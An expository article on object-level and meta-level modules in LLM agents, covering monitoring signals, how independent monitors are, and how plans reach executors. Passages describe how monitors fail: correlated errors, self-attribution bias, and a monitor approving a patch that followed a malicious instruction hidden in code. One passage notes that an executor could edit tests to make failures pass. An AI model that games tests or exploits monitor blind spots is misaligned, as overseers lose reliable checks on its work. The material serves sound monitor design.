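# Object-level and meta-level modules in LLM agents, and the interfaces between them

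## What the object level and the meta level are

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal over many steps, acting on its surroundings, such as files or web pages, and reading the results before it continues. Many agents divide the work between two groups of modules. Object-level modules do the task itself, such as reading code, writing a patch or looking up a figure. Meta-level modules are concerned with the progress, quality and cost of that work, and with what the object level should do next. Before LLMs, psychologists had taken these terms from logic to describe how people supervise their own memory, and AI researchers had adapted them for programs that reason under time limits. LLM papers now use them in at least two conflicting senses.

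### The agent and its loop

A language model by itself only continues a text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is the ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, processes its answers, runs tools for it and keeps track of state. A tool is any function the model can request, such as a shell command or a web search.

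*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, tool definitions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. The prompt grows with every pass, but it has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) that one model call can handle, input and output together. One user request can involve hundreds of tool calls, so Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set length.

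Loops of this kind go back to *ReAct* (2022), which expands the agent's action set from A to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. A thought is then an action that changes the context but not the environment. In a ReAct loop, one model alternates between reasoning, acting and reading the result, and any doubt about how the work is going has to appear in that same stream of text.

Suppose a code repository has one failing test. The test passes the string 03/04/2025 to a date parser with a British setting. The parser should return 3 April but returns 4 March. A developer asks a coding agent to fix it. The model opens the test and the parser, swaps day and month, and reruns the suite. The British test now passes, but two American tests fail. The model undoes the swap and adds a special case, after which the American tests pass and the British one fails again. With no person or program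 monitoring it, the agent could repeat this cycle for a long time.

### Two levels, then three

In *Metamemory*, the psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990) based their account of human memory on three principles: mental processes divide into levels, the meta level contains a dynamic model of the object level, and two flows of information, defined by their direction, connect the levels. Monitoring is the upward flow, in which the object level informs the meta level and changes its picture of the situation. Control is the downward flow, in which the meta level modifies the object level by starting, continuing or ending an action.

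Nelson and Narens compare the relation to a telephone handset, where monitoring is listening and control is speaking. A speaker learns nothing about the other end of the line by speaking, so a system that steers needs monitoring as a logically separate component. The relation is also asymmetric, because the object level has no model of the meta level. Nelson and Narens sketched arrangements that lack one or another of these properties. One has no feedback, and another, "spylike" arrangement has information about the system but cannot change it. In a third, two department chairmen discuss their departments, and neither is meta to the other. Many multi-agent LLM systems resemble this third arrangement. For example, two coding agents that comment on each other's patches are still peers, no matter how much they review.

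Inaccurate monitoring can still drive control. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens recount, students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it. They later recalled 49% of the items. The control half of the loop worked, since the students stopped studying when they judged themselves ready, but their judgments were inaccurate.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a benchmark for language models, takes a three-way classification from this framework. A system may monitor without controlling, control without monitoring, or couple the two. An agent that writes "this fix is probably wrong" and submits the fix anyway is monitoring without controlling. A harness that halts every run after thirty steps, regardless of how the run is going, is controlling without monitoring. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) applies the two levels to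 a single model. The model's attempts at a solution form the object level, and its self-assessments and a learned control rule form the meta level.

An agent's designer has to model the outside world explicitly, while a theory of memory can leave it mostly implicit. Cox and Raja (2008), in *Metareasoning*, therefore added a ground level, which is the environment where actions take effect. The object level reasons about what to do in that environment, and the meta level reasons about the object level's reasoning. Perception and action selection link the ground and object levels, just as monitoring and control link the object and meta levels.

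The basic meta-level decision in this scheme is whether to act or keep thinking. Cox and Raja consider a planner that always holds a current best plan and can improve it given more time. The meta level compares the expected gain from further planning with the loss from delay. If the gain is larger, the planner runs again; otherwise the agent executes the plan it has. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald had made this comparison precise by 1991, as the value of computation. The meta level can choose between planning and acting without perceiving the environment. Conversely, Meta-AQUA, a story-understanding program, takes no action at the ground level. When it fails to explain an event in a story, it passes a trace of its own reasoning to a learning component, which looks for the cause of the failure.

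### Where planning belongs

Cox and Raja put the planner at the object level because its plan concerns actions in the world. Only the decision whether to keep planning is meta-level. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) also treat planning, memory, tools and control flow as object-level components, and place monitoring of the whole run in a layer above. They find that most current agent frameworks lack this layer. Everyday usage on the AI Alignment Forum is similar. In *Object level and Meta level*, Langosco and plex call planning a project object-level and taking a course in project management more meta-level.

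Other LLM papers call the planner itself the meta level. Ferguson, Bundy and Nuamah (2026), in *Exploring the Meta-level Reasoning of Large Language Models*, define meta-level reasoning as high-level planning and object-level reasoning as low-level execution. One of their questions is which country in Western Europe had the highest secondary school enrolment in 2017. The meta-level part is working out that the answer requires an indicator code, a list of countries, a value for each country and a maximum. The object-level part is fetching and comparing the values. *ReMA* (2025) splits a reasoning system similarly, with one agent that produces "meta-thinking" and another that carries out the detailed steps.

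Ferguson and colleagues trace this usage to symbolic AI, where Michael Genesereth in 1983 described meta-level actions as those that decide which object-level actions to perform. By that description, every planner is meta-level. In automated theorem proving, where much of the vocabulary developed, the steps are themselves inferences, so a plan of steps is a plan for reasoning and the two senses coincide. Similarly, in psychology, a student's plan for dividing four hours of revision is metacognitive because it concerns the student's own learning. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) lists planning under metacognitive control, in line with that tradition, and also reports that researchers have no agreed definition of metacognition for language models.

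The term "meta" becomes confusing when it is applied to an agent whose plan concerns lamps or files. *MPO* (2025) trains a "meta planner" for agents that carry out tasks such as looking at a CD under a desk lamp. The "meta plan" is a general outline of household steps, which may well help the agent but contains nothing about the agent's reasoning.

A workable test is whether a module's output is about the world or about the agent's own computation. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) draws nearly this line. It separates how reasoning proceeds (by association or by formal rule) from what the reasoning concerns (objects in the task or the reasoning process), and treats the two as independent. It counts breaking a task into steps as meta-level, which is defensible for its own question-answering benchmarks but much less so for a plan to edit three files.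 The test also helps explain a complaint in *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025), a survey of training methods for reasoning, that researchers study how to plan for a task and neglect planning itself. Listing the files to edit is planning for a task, while choosing how to decompose an unfamiliar kind of problem concerns planning itself and is meta-level by this test.

Object-level and meta-level outputs also require different evidence to refute. Anyone can open the file to check a claim that the parser assumes month-first dates. Checking a claim that the current approach has stalled requires the record of past attempts, and even that record doesn't show what the next attempt would have produced.

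Some modules are hard to classify as object-level or meta-level. In *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture*, Cox, Oates and Perlis (2011) describe the Meta-Cognitive Loop, a module that attaches to a host such as a robot, compares the expected results of actions with the actual ones, and guides a response when they differ. They acknowledge in a footnote that its uses in robot navigation and reinforcement learning were not metacognitive in the strict sense, partly because the module monitored and controlled behavior directly rather than beliefs. Modules that check finished work are also hard to classify. "The patch mishandles a missing locale" is a statement about code, which an ordinary object-level reviewer could produce. "The patch isn't ready, so make another attempt" is about the run. One module can produce both statements, so the labels apply better to outputs than to modules.

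### The date repair, step by step

Suppose the date-parsing agent has separate modules. At the object level, a planner sets out steps and an executor carries them out. At the meta level, a monitor observes and judges this work, and a controller decides what the object level does next. Papers often call the controller an "orchestrator" and the executors it dispatches "workers". The run might go as follows.

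| Step | Level |
|---|---|
| The test runner returns 4 March where the test expects 3 April | Ground |
| The executor reads the code and concludes that the parser assumes month-first dates | Object |
| The planner lists three steps: swap the order, save the file, rerun the suite | Object |
| The executor edits the file | Object-level choice, ground-level effect |
| The British test passes and two American tests fail | Ground |
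| The executor replaces the swap with a special case, and the British test fails again | Object-level choice, ground-level effect |
| The monitor flags that two edits have only exchanged one failure for another | Meta (monitoring) |
| The controller drops this approach, orders a rollback and sends a fresh worker to find where the locale setting gets lost | Meta (control) |
| The worker finds a calling function that never passes the locale on, and fixes it | Object |
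| All the date tests pass | Ground |
| The controller decides that another review isn't worth its cost and ends the run | Meta (control) |

Ferguson and colleagues would presumably move the planner's list to the meta level. The controller's order mixes the two levels even under the stricter test, because abandoning an approach is a decision about the agent's work, while the rollback changes files and the hint about the locale is a guess about the code.

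### Whether metareasoning is a kind of reasoning at all

Cox and Raja's short manifesto grew into a book, *Metareasoning*. In the introduction, they conceded that the term "metareasoning" is overloaded and has no consensus definition. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, went further in *Review of Metareasoning* and asked what separates the work in the book from the rest of computer science.

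One chapter describes a robot that expects an office at the end of a corridor and finds a cupboard. According to the chapter, without meta-level reasoning the robot would take the cupboard for a very small office. Davis replied that this is ordinary belief update, for which Bayesian methods and several others already exist. Davis also drew on Robert Kowalski's 1979 argument that an algorithm consists of logic plus control. On that view, much of computing, from dynamic programming to database query optimization, consists of adjusting a control regime. Davis's clearest example is the chess program Deep Thought, which selected particular positions in its search tree for deeper analysis. Making moves is the ground level, evaluating the tree is the object level, and choosing where to look deeper is the meta level. Although the program fits this three-level description exactly, people don't generally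 call what it does metareasoning. Davis asked whether they should and, if not, what the difference is.

Asking what the output is about puts the cupboard example at the object level, since a belief about a room is a belief about the world. This test still counts the chess program as meta-level, and probably any test should, because selective deepening is a form of meta-level control. Davis's examples make it hard to maintain that metareasoning is a special faculty with its own methods. The distinction is still useful in practice when drawing it changes a design and the changed design performs measurably better or worse.

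*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents with the same workers, the same means of delegating to them and the same nominal allowance of model calls. Both agents made control decisions. The Direct Control Agent chose each action in a single call over its full accumulated history. The Meta-Reasoning Agent had a controller that kept a compact account of the run and deliberated in stages before assigning work. The tests covered three models on four benchmarks. Three were sets of reasoning problems, with 100 calls per problem. In the fourth, ProgramBench, an agent gets up to 1,200 calls to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read.

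The Meta-Reasoning Agent scored higher than direct control in all 12 pairings. The average gain on each benchmark was between 3.6 and 4.2 points, and individual gains ranged from 0.4 to 9.2. With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, it scored 71.5% against 63.7%. Smaller call limits hurt its performance. With Opus 4.8 on ProgramBench and a limit of 400 calls, it scored 56.6%, below direct control's 62.7%. Deliberation uses calls that workers could have used on the task, and in a short run the benefit may never make up for the lost calls. A repair as small as the date parser's could well be that short.

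This partly answers Davis. Dahal and colleagues changed the staging, the length of the controller's context and its access to memory together, and they note that their comparison can't separate the effects. Keeping prompts short might have produced some of the same gains, and an engineer could do that without knowing about metareasoning.

### Four ways to separate modules

Calling a controller or monitor "separate" can mean four different things, and any one of them may be true of a system without the others.

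The simplest form of separation is by prompt or role, where the same model receives different instructions for different jobs. After the second failed edit to the date parser, the harness could tell the model, in the same conversation, to act as a reviewer. The reviewer would still see everything the executor wrote, including its argument for the special case. *ReMA* starts from an arrangement with even less separation, in which a single model call produces some "meta-thinking" and then the solution.

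Separation by context means that modules read different text. In Dahal and colleagues' system, a worker sees the task, an instruction and any earlier outputs the controller selects for it, but not the controller's private deliberation. The controller reads a summary and looks up stored outputs when it needs them. The controller's running account stayed in the thousands to tens of thousands of characters, while the Direct Control Agent's history passed one million on the longest proof-writing runs. The separation is incomplete because a coding worker can open files the controller never gave it, so two workers with separate prompts may still influence each other through the repository.

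Modules can also differ in their weights, the learned parameters of the model. The meta planner in *MPO* is a lightweight model trained separately, first on example plans and then on pairs of better and worse ones. It has its own weights, and its output is object-level by the test above. Dahal and colleagues did the reverse, running their controller and workers on the same underlying model without fine-tuning the controller. These modules differed in prompt, context and what each could do.

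A module's authority covers which actions it may take and whether its decisions bind other modules. In that system, only the controller can assign work or end the run, but it can't write the final answer itself. It has to pick an output already in memory, and if none will do, it must have a worker produce another. Codex instead divides authority between the model and the harness. The model keeps a plan by calling a tool named update_plan in the same context in which it edits files, so its planning isn't separated from its execution. But the harness confines the shell tool to a sandbox and sets out when the model must ask the user before running a command. Bolin adds that this sandbox doesn't cover tools from outside servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

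These choices determine which errors a monitor can catch. A second copy of the same model with a fresh context isn't influenced by the executor's reasons for adding the special case, but it probably shares habits learned in training, such as reading 03/04 as 4 March. A monitor with different weights might catch that error, but the bad patch still goes in unless the monitor has the authority to stop it or something with that authority reads its warnings.

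## What the controller can observe

A controller with the authority to stop a bad patch still needs evidence that the patch is bad. In the date-parser repair, that evidence could come from the executor's own estimate of whether the fix works, from its reasoning and the log of its edits, from numbers inside the model, or from a test run. The simplest of these signals needs only a few extra tokens, while the most demanding may need more compute than the repair.

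### Discrimination and calibration

Suppose a monitor gives every answer a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for answers more likely to be right. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. AUROC is 0.5 for scores unrelated to correctness and 1 for a perfect ranking.

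Calibration is how closely the scores match observed frequencies. If scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch, and an ECE of 0 is perfect. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bands by score, take the gap in each band between the average score and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers.

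A score can have either property without the other. Take ten answers, five right and five wrong, and two monitors:

| Monitor | Score for each right answer | Score for each wrong answer | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 |

Monitor A scores the right answer higher than the wrong one in all 25 pairs. But it gives right answers 0.95 and wrong answers 0.85, so its ECE is (0.05 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.45. Monitor B gives every answer 0.50, and half of them are right, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to redo.

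Monitor A is easy to repair, because a few labelled examples will show an engineer that a score of 0.85 means "wrong" and that the cutoff should be 0.9. No such adjustment can help monitor B, which gives every answer the same score. Discrimination is therefore the first property to look for, although a controller also needs calibration if it weighs the probability of failure against the downside of intervening. Even with a well-calibrated probability, the decision to interrupt a run also depends on what the interruption would do.

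### What each signal costs and how it misleads

The controller can ask the executor how confident it is, which adds a line to the executor's output, but the reported confidence tends to be too high. Liu and colleagues report in their survey that language models are overconfident on many tasks and, unlike people, have trouble adjusting their confidence to match their actual performance. In debates between models, certainty rose as the debate went on, and the two sides reported confidence levels that couldn't both be justified. An executor that has failed three times may well report as much confidence in its fourth attempt as in its first.

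A reasoning trace is the text a model writes on the way to its answer, so a monitor only has to read it, not generate it. The trace contains details that a single number lacks, such as an assumption about month order. But it also presents an argument for the model's conclusion, and a monitor that reads the argument may accept it. According to Liu and colleagues, long traces improved models' answers but worsened the models' assessments of those answers. Reasoning models can also reinforce an error by reflecting on it badly, and their final answers sometimes contradict the reasoning that precedes them.

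The harness writes the action log, so an executor can't change what the log contains by how it describes its work. In the date repair, the log contains two edits that exchanged one failure for another, however promising the executor made them sound. A log takes little space to store, but reading a long one can take a lot of compute, and a controller that reads a summary instead may miss the line that matters. A log also leaves the purpose of actions unclear. An executor that opens the same file five times could be stuck or carefully checking its work.

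Token probabilities are the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word fragment. Reading them takes almost no extra computation when a provider returns them, but many providers don't. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) could not get them for GPT-5 or any of the Claude models in the study. For three of the smaller Claude models, Ackerman instead asked each question repeatedly and used the frequency of the most common answer, which multiplies the number of model calls. Where probabilities were available, the one a model gave its chosen answer had an AUROC between 0.5, which is no better than chance, and 0.75, which is moderate. Models in thinking mode reason at length before answering and had mostly settled on an answer by the time they produced it, so their probabilities hardly varied. A code patch also has no single answer token whose probability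 a controller could look up.

A probe is a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, that reads a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) and predicts whether a claim is true. It needs access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) trained a similar classifier to find false claims that two models both accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the kinds of data it was trained on, but between 0.64 and 0.66 on unfamiliar datasets. A coding agent in a new repository is probably closer to the unfamiliar case.

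A test run doesn't depend on any model's opinion. The date tests might finish in seconds, but a large suite takes time on every check, and a robot simulator also takes considerable effort to build. Tests can miss errors in cases they don't cover. If the repository had contained only the British test, the first swap would have passed and the controller would have ended the run with every American date broken. An executor with write access to the test files can also make a failing test pass by editing it, so the harness has to protect those files or compare them with the originals. Simulators have errors too, so a gripper that holds a cup in simulation may drop a real one.

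Where no test exists, a controller can ask another model to check the result. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that checking helped most on mathematics and logic puzzles. Checking a completed Sudoku, for example, is much easier than solving one. But checking a recalled fact takes essentially the same knowledge as recalling it, so a model that got the fact wrong has little knowledge to check it with.

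### A harness that acts on stated confidence

*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (May 2026) describes a controller that runs on stated confidence alone. The paper first compares nine models on 100 problems. For most of them, accuracy rose with the confidence they stated before and after solving. But low confidence didn't reliably lead to more reasoning. Anthropic's models often wrote less on problems they were confident about, while several open-weight models wrote more. The harness therefore adds a rule that triggers extra work when confidence is low.

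For each problem, the harness first prompts the model, without allowing any calculation, for a "feeling of knowing", a score from 0 to 1 for whether it seems to know the answer. The model then solves the problem and, in the same call, gives a "judgment of learning", a score for how likely its answer is to be right, with a short reason. Both terms come from the psychology of memory. A small classifier takes the two scores and either stops or starts another attempt, up to a total of four.

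The classifier has to be fitted separately for each model, because a score of 0.8 from one model may be equivalent to 0.5 from another. The fitting uses 100 problems in text, code and images that don't overlap with the test questions. The search tried 134 configurations on those 100 problems and kept the best, which probably inflates the reported quality of the fitted rule.

Each new attempt is given the earlier answers, their confidence scores and the reasons for doubt, along with an instruction to try a different method. It isn't given the earlier reasoning, since that might lead it to repeat the same mistake. If there are several attempts, a separate selector receives their reasoning and answers in random order and picks one by number, but can't write its own answer.

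The harness hides every confidence score from the selector. Post-solve confidence varied widely between problems, with a standard deviation of 0.270, but little between attempts at the same problem, where the median standard deviation was 0.048. Confidence can therefore show which problems need more work, but it gives almost no help in choosing among four attempts at the same problem. For a question about the present-day Vietnamese province where the Ming general Mu Sheng first suffered a major defeat, the model gave a confidence of 0.30 before solving and 0.18 after, and its four attempts named four different provinces. The selector correctly chose Nam Dinh from the reasoning.

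The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,859 questions and compared the harness with four other ways of using extra computation. In Self-Refine, the model criticizes and revises its own solution. Budget forcing appends a cue such as "Wait" when the model is about to finish early. The other two generate four attempts per question. One scores the attempts with a separate reward model, and the other has a language model read them all and give the final answer.

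| Method | Accuracy | Attempts per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Four attempts, reward model picks | 49.8% | 4.0 | $1.32 |
| Budget forcing | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
| Self-Refine | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Four attempts, language model aggregates | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Confidence harness | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The harness gained 8.6 points at 2.7 times the cost of a single attempt. It beat the methods that always make four attempts, at a little over half their cost. Self-Refine cost less per point gained, adding about four points for 16 cents. With the harness, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 60.0% on expert-level science questions, from 74.3% to 84.3% on coding problems and from 36.1% to 41.1% on visual reasoning. Accuracy rose by almost 20 points on the hard coding problems and fell slightly on the easy ones.

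The gains also depended on how confident the model was after its first attempt. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on low-confidence problems and from 36% to 55% on medium-confidence ones, but fell from 67% to 64% on high-confidence ones.

It's less clear how much of the improvement comes from using confidence and how much from trying again. In a smaller test on 100 questions, the full harness scored 47.0%, a single attempt scored 44.0%, and retrying at random with the same average number of attempts scored 45.7%. The 95% interval for the harness's score ran from 37% to 57%, so the test can't distinguish these results. Showing new attempts the full earlier reasoning lowered the score to 40.0%, which is consistent with the worry about traces but falls within the same interval. The evidence on stopping is stronger. When the harness stopped after one attempt, that attempt was right 76.7% of the time,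 compared with 42.6% when stopping was random. Confidence identified answers worth leaving alone, which saves money even if the retries are no better than random ones.

The method also depends on the model. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* required an AUROC of at least 0.60 and an ECE of at most 0.15, and only Sonnet 4.6, of the nine models tested, met both thresholds on every measure. Its post-solve confidence had an AUROC of 0.745. The open-weight model GPT-OSS ranked its answers better, with an AUROC of 0.873, but like monitor A it was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.408. Fitting a rule to its two confidence scores cut the ECE to 0.056. Gemma 4's pre-solve confidence had an AUROC of 0.534, barely above chance, so refitting that score alone would not produce a useful ranking. Only Sonnet 4.6 went through the full experiment, and only on self-contained questions, which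 a model can restart from scratch. An agent that has edited a repository has to roll back its changes first.

### How far models know their own limits

A deeper problem with stated confidence is that models are trained on a great deal of human writing about being sure and unsure, so they can produce a convincing self-report that isn't based on their own state. Ackerman (ICLR 2026) avoided self-reports by designing two games in which any self-knowledge would have to show up in a model's choices.

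In the Delegate Game, a model sees how often a teammate has been right, then decides for each new question whether to answer or hand it over. The aim is to maximize the team's score, so a model with access to its own uncertainty should hand over the questions it would get wrong. A controller faces a similar choice when it decides whether to keep a job or pass it on. Ackerman compared the models' choices with their earlier results on the same questions, controlling for surface cues such as topic and length. Many models showed a real effect, but the partial correlation between having been right and choosing to answer never exceeded 0.3. Replacing correctness with the uncertainty in the model's token probabilities raised the highest correlation to nearly 0.5.

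A question's apparent difficulty was often at least as good a predictor of delegation as the model's own record. Nearly 30% of the cues that predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on them. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 got its team to score higher than either partner would have alone, by 5.4 points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

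The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The model sees a question it has answered before and is told, sometimes falsely, that its answer was wrong. It doesn't see that answer, so to change it reliably, it has to work out what it would have said. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Ackerman could rule out the alternative explanations tested, such as random guessing, on both question sets.

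Newer models generally did better in both games. The newest model tested dates from August 2025, so the study's figures are probably too low for current models. Even so, they make it hard to justify a controller whose only input is the executor's self-reports.

### How independent a second model is

A separate monitor helps only when it's right about something the executor got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more on errors when they shared a company or a base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even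 when they shared neither. Using the two strongest models on the market as executor and monitor may therefore provide less independence than their different makers suggest.

Gorbett and colleagues give an exact expression for the damage. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two models each accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is then

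p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

The p₁p₂ term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the rest comes from correlation. Suppose an executor and a monitor each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, 4% of false claims would get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% would. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving the monitor's error rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 6.3%.

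Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations with one kind of activation probe on 15 open-weight models. The correlations averaged 0.36 for pairs within a model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. With that probe, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind of probe, the shares were 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a designer would learn much more by measuring a particular pair than by checking who made the models. Switching to a monitor from a different family could easily make monitoring worse if the new monitor is also less accurate.

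Lu and colleagues found a clearer advantage for mixing model families. They measured "verifier gain", the accuracy of the answers a checking model accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers it was given. If a solver is right 60% of the time and the accepted answers are right 75% of the time, the gain is 15 points. Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checking those of other families. The more a solver's solutions resembled the checker's own, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. The strongest solvers gained almost nothing from checking their own solutions, perhaps because they had already checked them while solving. Qwen3 models wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, while the older Llama 3 models did so in only 1 or 2%.

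These two results are compatible. Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge the same ready-made claims, while the checkers in Lu and colleagues' experiments judged answers that a model had produced, and could be swayed by answers that resembled their own. An agent's monitor usually judges model output too, so it could be swayed in the same way. But part of the cross-family advantage may arise because a strong model's partners from other families include many weaker models, whose mistakes are easier to catch and whose scores have more room to rise.

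A monitor can also share the executor's context. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models rate the same actions presented in different places in a conversation. When a model rated its own code patch in a fresh context, as if the user had supplied it, its ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC was 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same response that produced it, and 0.92 when it did so in a later turn of the same conversation. Ratings rose most for the patches that didn't work. Neither explicitly stating that the model had written the patch nor changing the amount of reasoning had much effect. In one setting, a monitor became five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code.

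The confidence harness collects its post-solve score in the same call as the answer, which was the weakest arrangement in these tests. A separate call in a fresh context would cost more but might well give the classifier better scores. Khullar and colleagues also point out that developers often test monitors on fixed examples written by someone else. The bias is weak or absent on such examples, so a monitor can look better in testing than it will be when it reviews its own work.

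Adding monitors helps less when they tend to make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families vote on how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they provide as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. The nine judges had a correlation of 0.391, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more judges at that correlation could not raise the figure above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Its unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, while those of independent judges with the same accuracy would almost always have been right. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people, often on sentences that people read differently, so some of the shared errors may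 be defensible readings, which is less likely when judging whether a patch passes its tests.

A controller can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues present models with each claim and its opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and two models that each accept both must share an error. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could prove errors in 2% to 11% of the jointly accepted claims. The check misses errors that both models make consistently. Two models that read 03/04/2025 as 4 March under a British setting will accept "4 March", reject "3 April" and pass, though the developer's original failing test exposes the mistake.

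## How a plan reaches the executor

In many agents, the controller's decisions reach the executor through a plan. The planner in the date-parser repair wrote three steps: swap the day and month, save the file, and rerun the suite. The harness could paste the whole list into the executor's prompt and leave the model to follow it, or it could supply each step only after the previous one is done. Either way, some module has to decide what to do with the plan when the American tests fail.

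### Four ways to organize a plan

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) sorts planning agents into four patterns. In one of them, the predefined plan, the planner writes every step before the executor starts, and the plan never changes. The executor still reads the result of each action, but only to carry out the current step. For example, it can work out which counter the mug is on, but not that the task no longer needs a mug.

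In a sequential plan, the executor carries out one step, the planner reads the result and revises the remaining steps if necessary, and the cycle repeats. The planner would receive the two failing American tests after the first edit and could drop the swap before the executor built anything on it.

A hierarchical plan is a tree. An orchestrator breaks the task into subgoals and the subgoals into smaller jobs, sends the jobs to workers and combines their results. The workers must complete every branch. For example, one worker finds where a locale setting gets lost, and another fixes the function that loses it.

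In a search plan, the planner writes up to four candidate plans as competing branches, and the harness runs each one from a fresh copy of the environment. A judge model then scores summaries of the runs against a rubric based on the task description, without access to the benchmark's own result. This only works if the harness can reset the environment, which is easy for a repository but impossible after an irreversible action such as sending an email.

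An agent can replan only when a tool call fails, which is an option between never replanning and replanning after every step. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani et al., 2026) compares this approach with step-by-step planning. Let q be the user's question, a₁, a₂, … the tool calls, o₁, o₂, … their results, and π the model. A step-by-step agent draws each call from π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁). A full-plan agent draws the whole sequence from π(q) and, if call k fails, draws a new plan from π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ). When a call fails, both agents have the same information, but the full-plan agent has made fewer model calls.

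One example from Otani and colleagues asks whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. A planner can lay out all four calls in advance: look up Google, look up Instagram, find its parent, and compare. On about 3,000 questions over databases and Wikipedia, with four models, they found no evidence that step-by-step planning was more accurate, and the full plan used a half to a third of the tokens. They expect step-by-step planning to keep an advantage in exploratory or fast-changing tasks. Their trigger for replanning was crude. A database call counted as failed only if it returned no valid result, so a call that returned the wrong company's headcount would not trigger replanning. In the date repair, the bad swap saves without an error, so the agent would replan only if its trigger also covered failing tests.

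### A plan as text and a plan as control flow

The simplest way to deliver a plan is to put it in the executor's context, as advice the executor can ignore. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such plans help in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a harness for repairing code. SWE-agent's standard prompt contains a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. Four models, all released in 2025 or earlier, worked on 497 real GitHub issues with this plan, with no plan, and with six variations on the plan.

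Removing the plan lowered every model's success rate. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small lost little, because they already worked in roughly the plan's order. Repeating the plan every five steps raised success for all four models, which is consistent with the suspicion that a plan loses influence as file contents and error messages accumulate after it. *From Plan to Action* also concludes that a plan with a phase missing is worse than no plan. That result is partly due to DeepSeek-R1, which produced malformed tool calls on 349 issues when the plan lacked the reproduction phase.

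Alternatively, the harness can hold the plan. It stores the steps, shows the model the current one, records the result and moves on, so the model can do a step badly but can't skip it. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026), a design proposal without experiments, extends this design. The plan is a graph with steps as nodes and dependencies as edges, and the harness starts every step whose dependencies have finished. In Wei's example, an ordinary agent loop takes 11 turns to fix a bug, while the graph takes 6 rounds because independent searches and file reads run in parallel. The graph stays fixed within each version of the plan, and a new version is allowed only after smaller repairs have failed.

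### What a generic executor does with a plan

Oota and colleagues compared three conditions. The first was a plain ReAct loop with no plan. In the second, the model chose one of the four patterns and wrote a plan, which went into the context of the same ReAct loop. In the third, the model only named a pattern, and ordinary software sent the task to an executor built to enforce that pattern. They also ran every task with every pattern to see how well each performed regardless of the model's choice.

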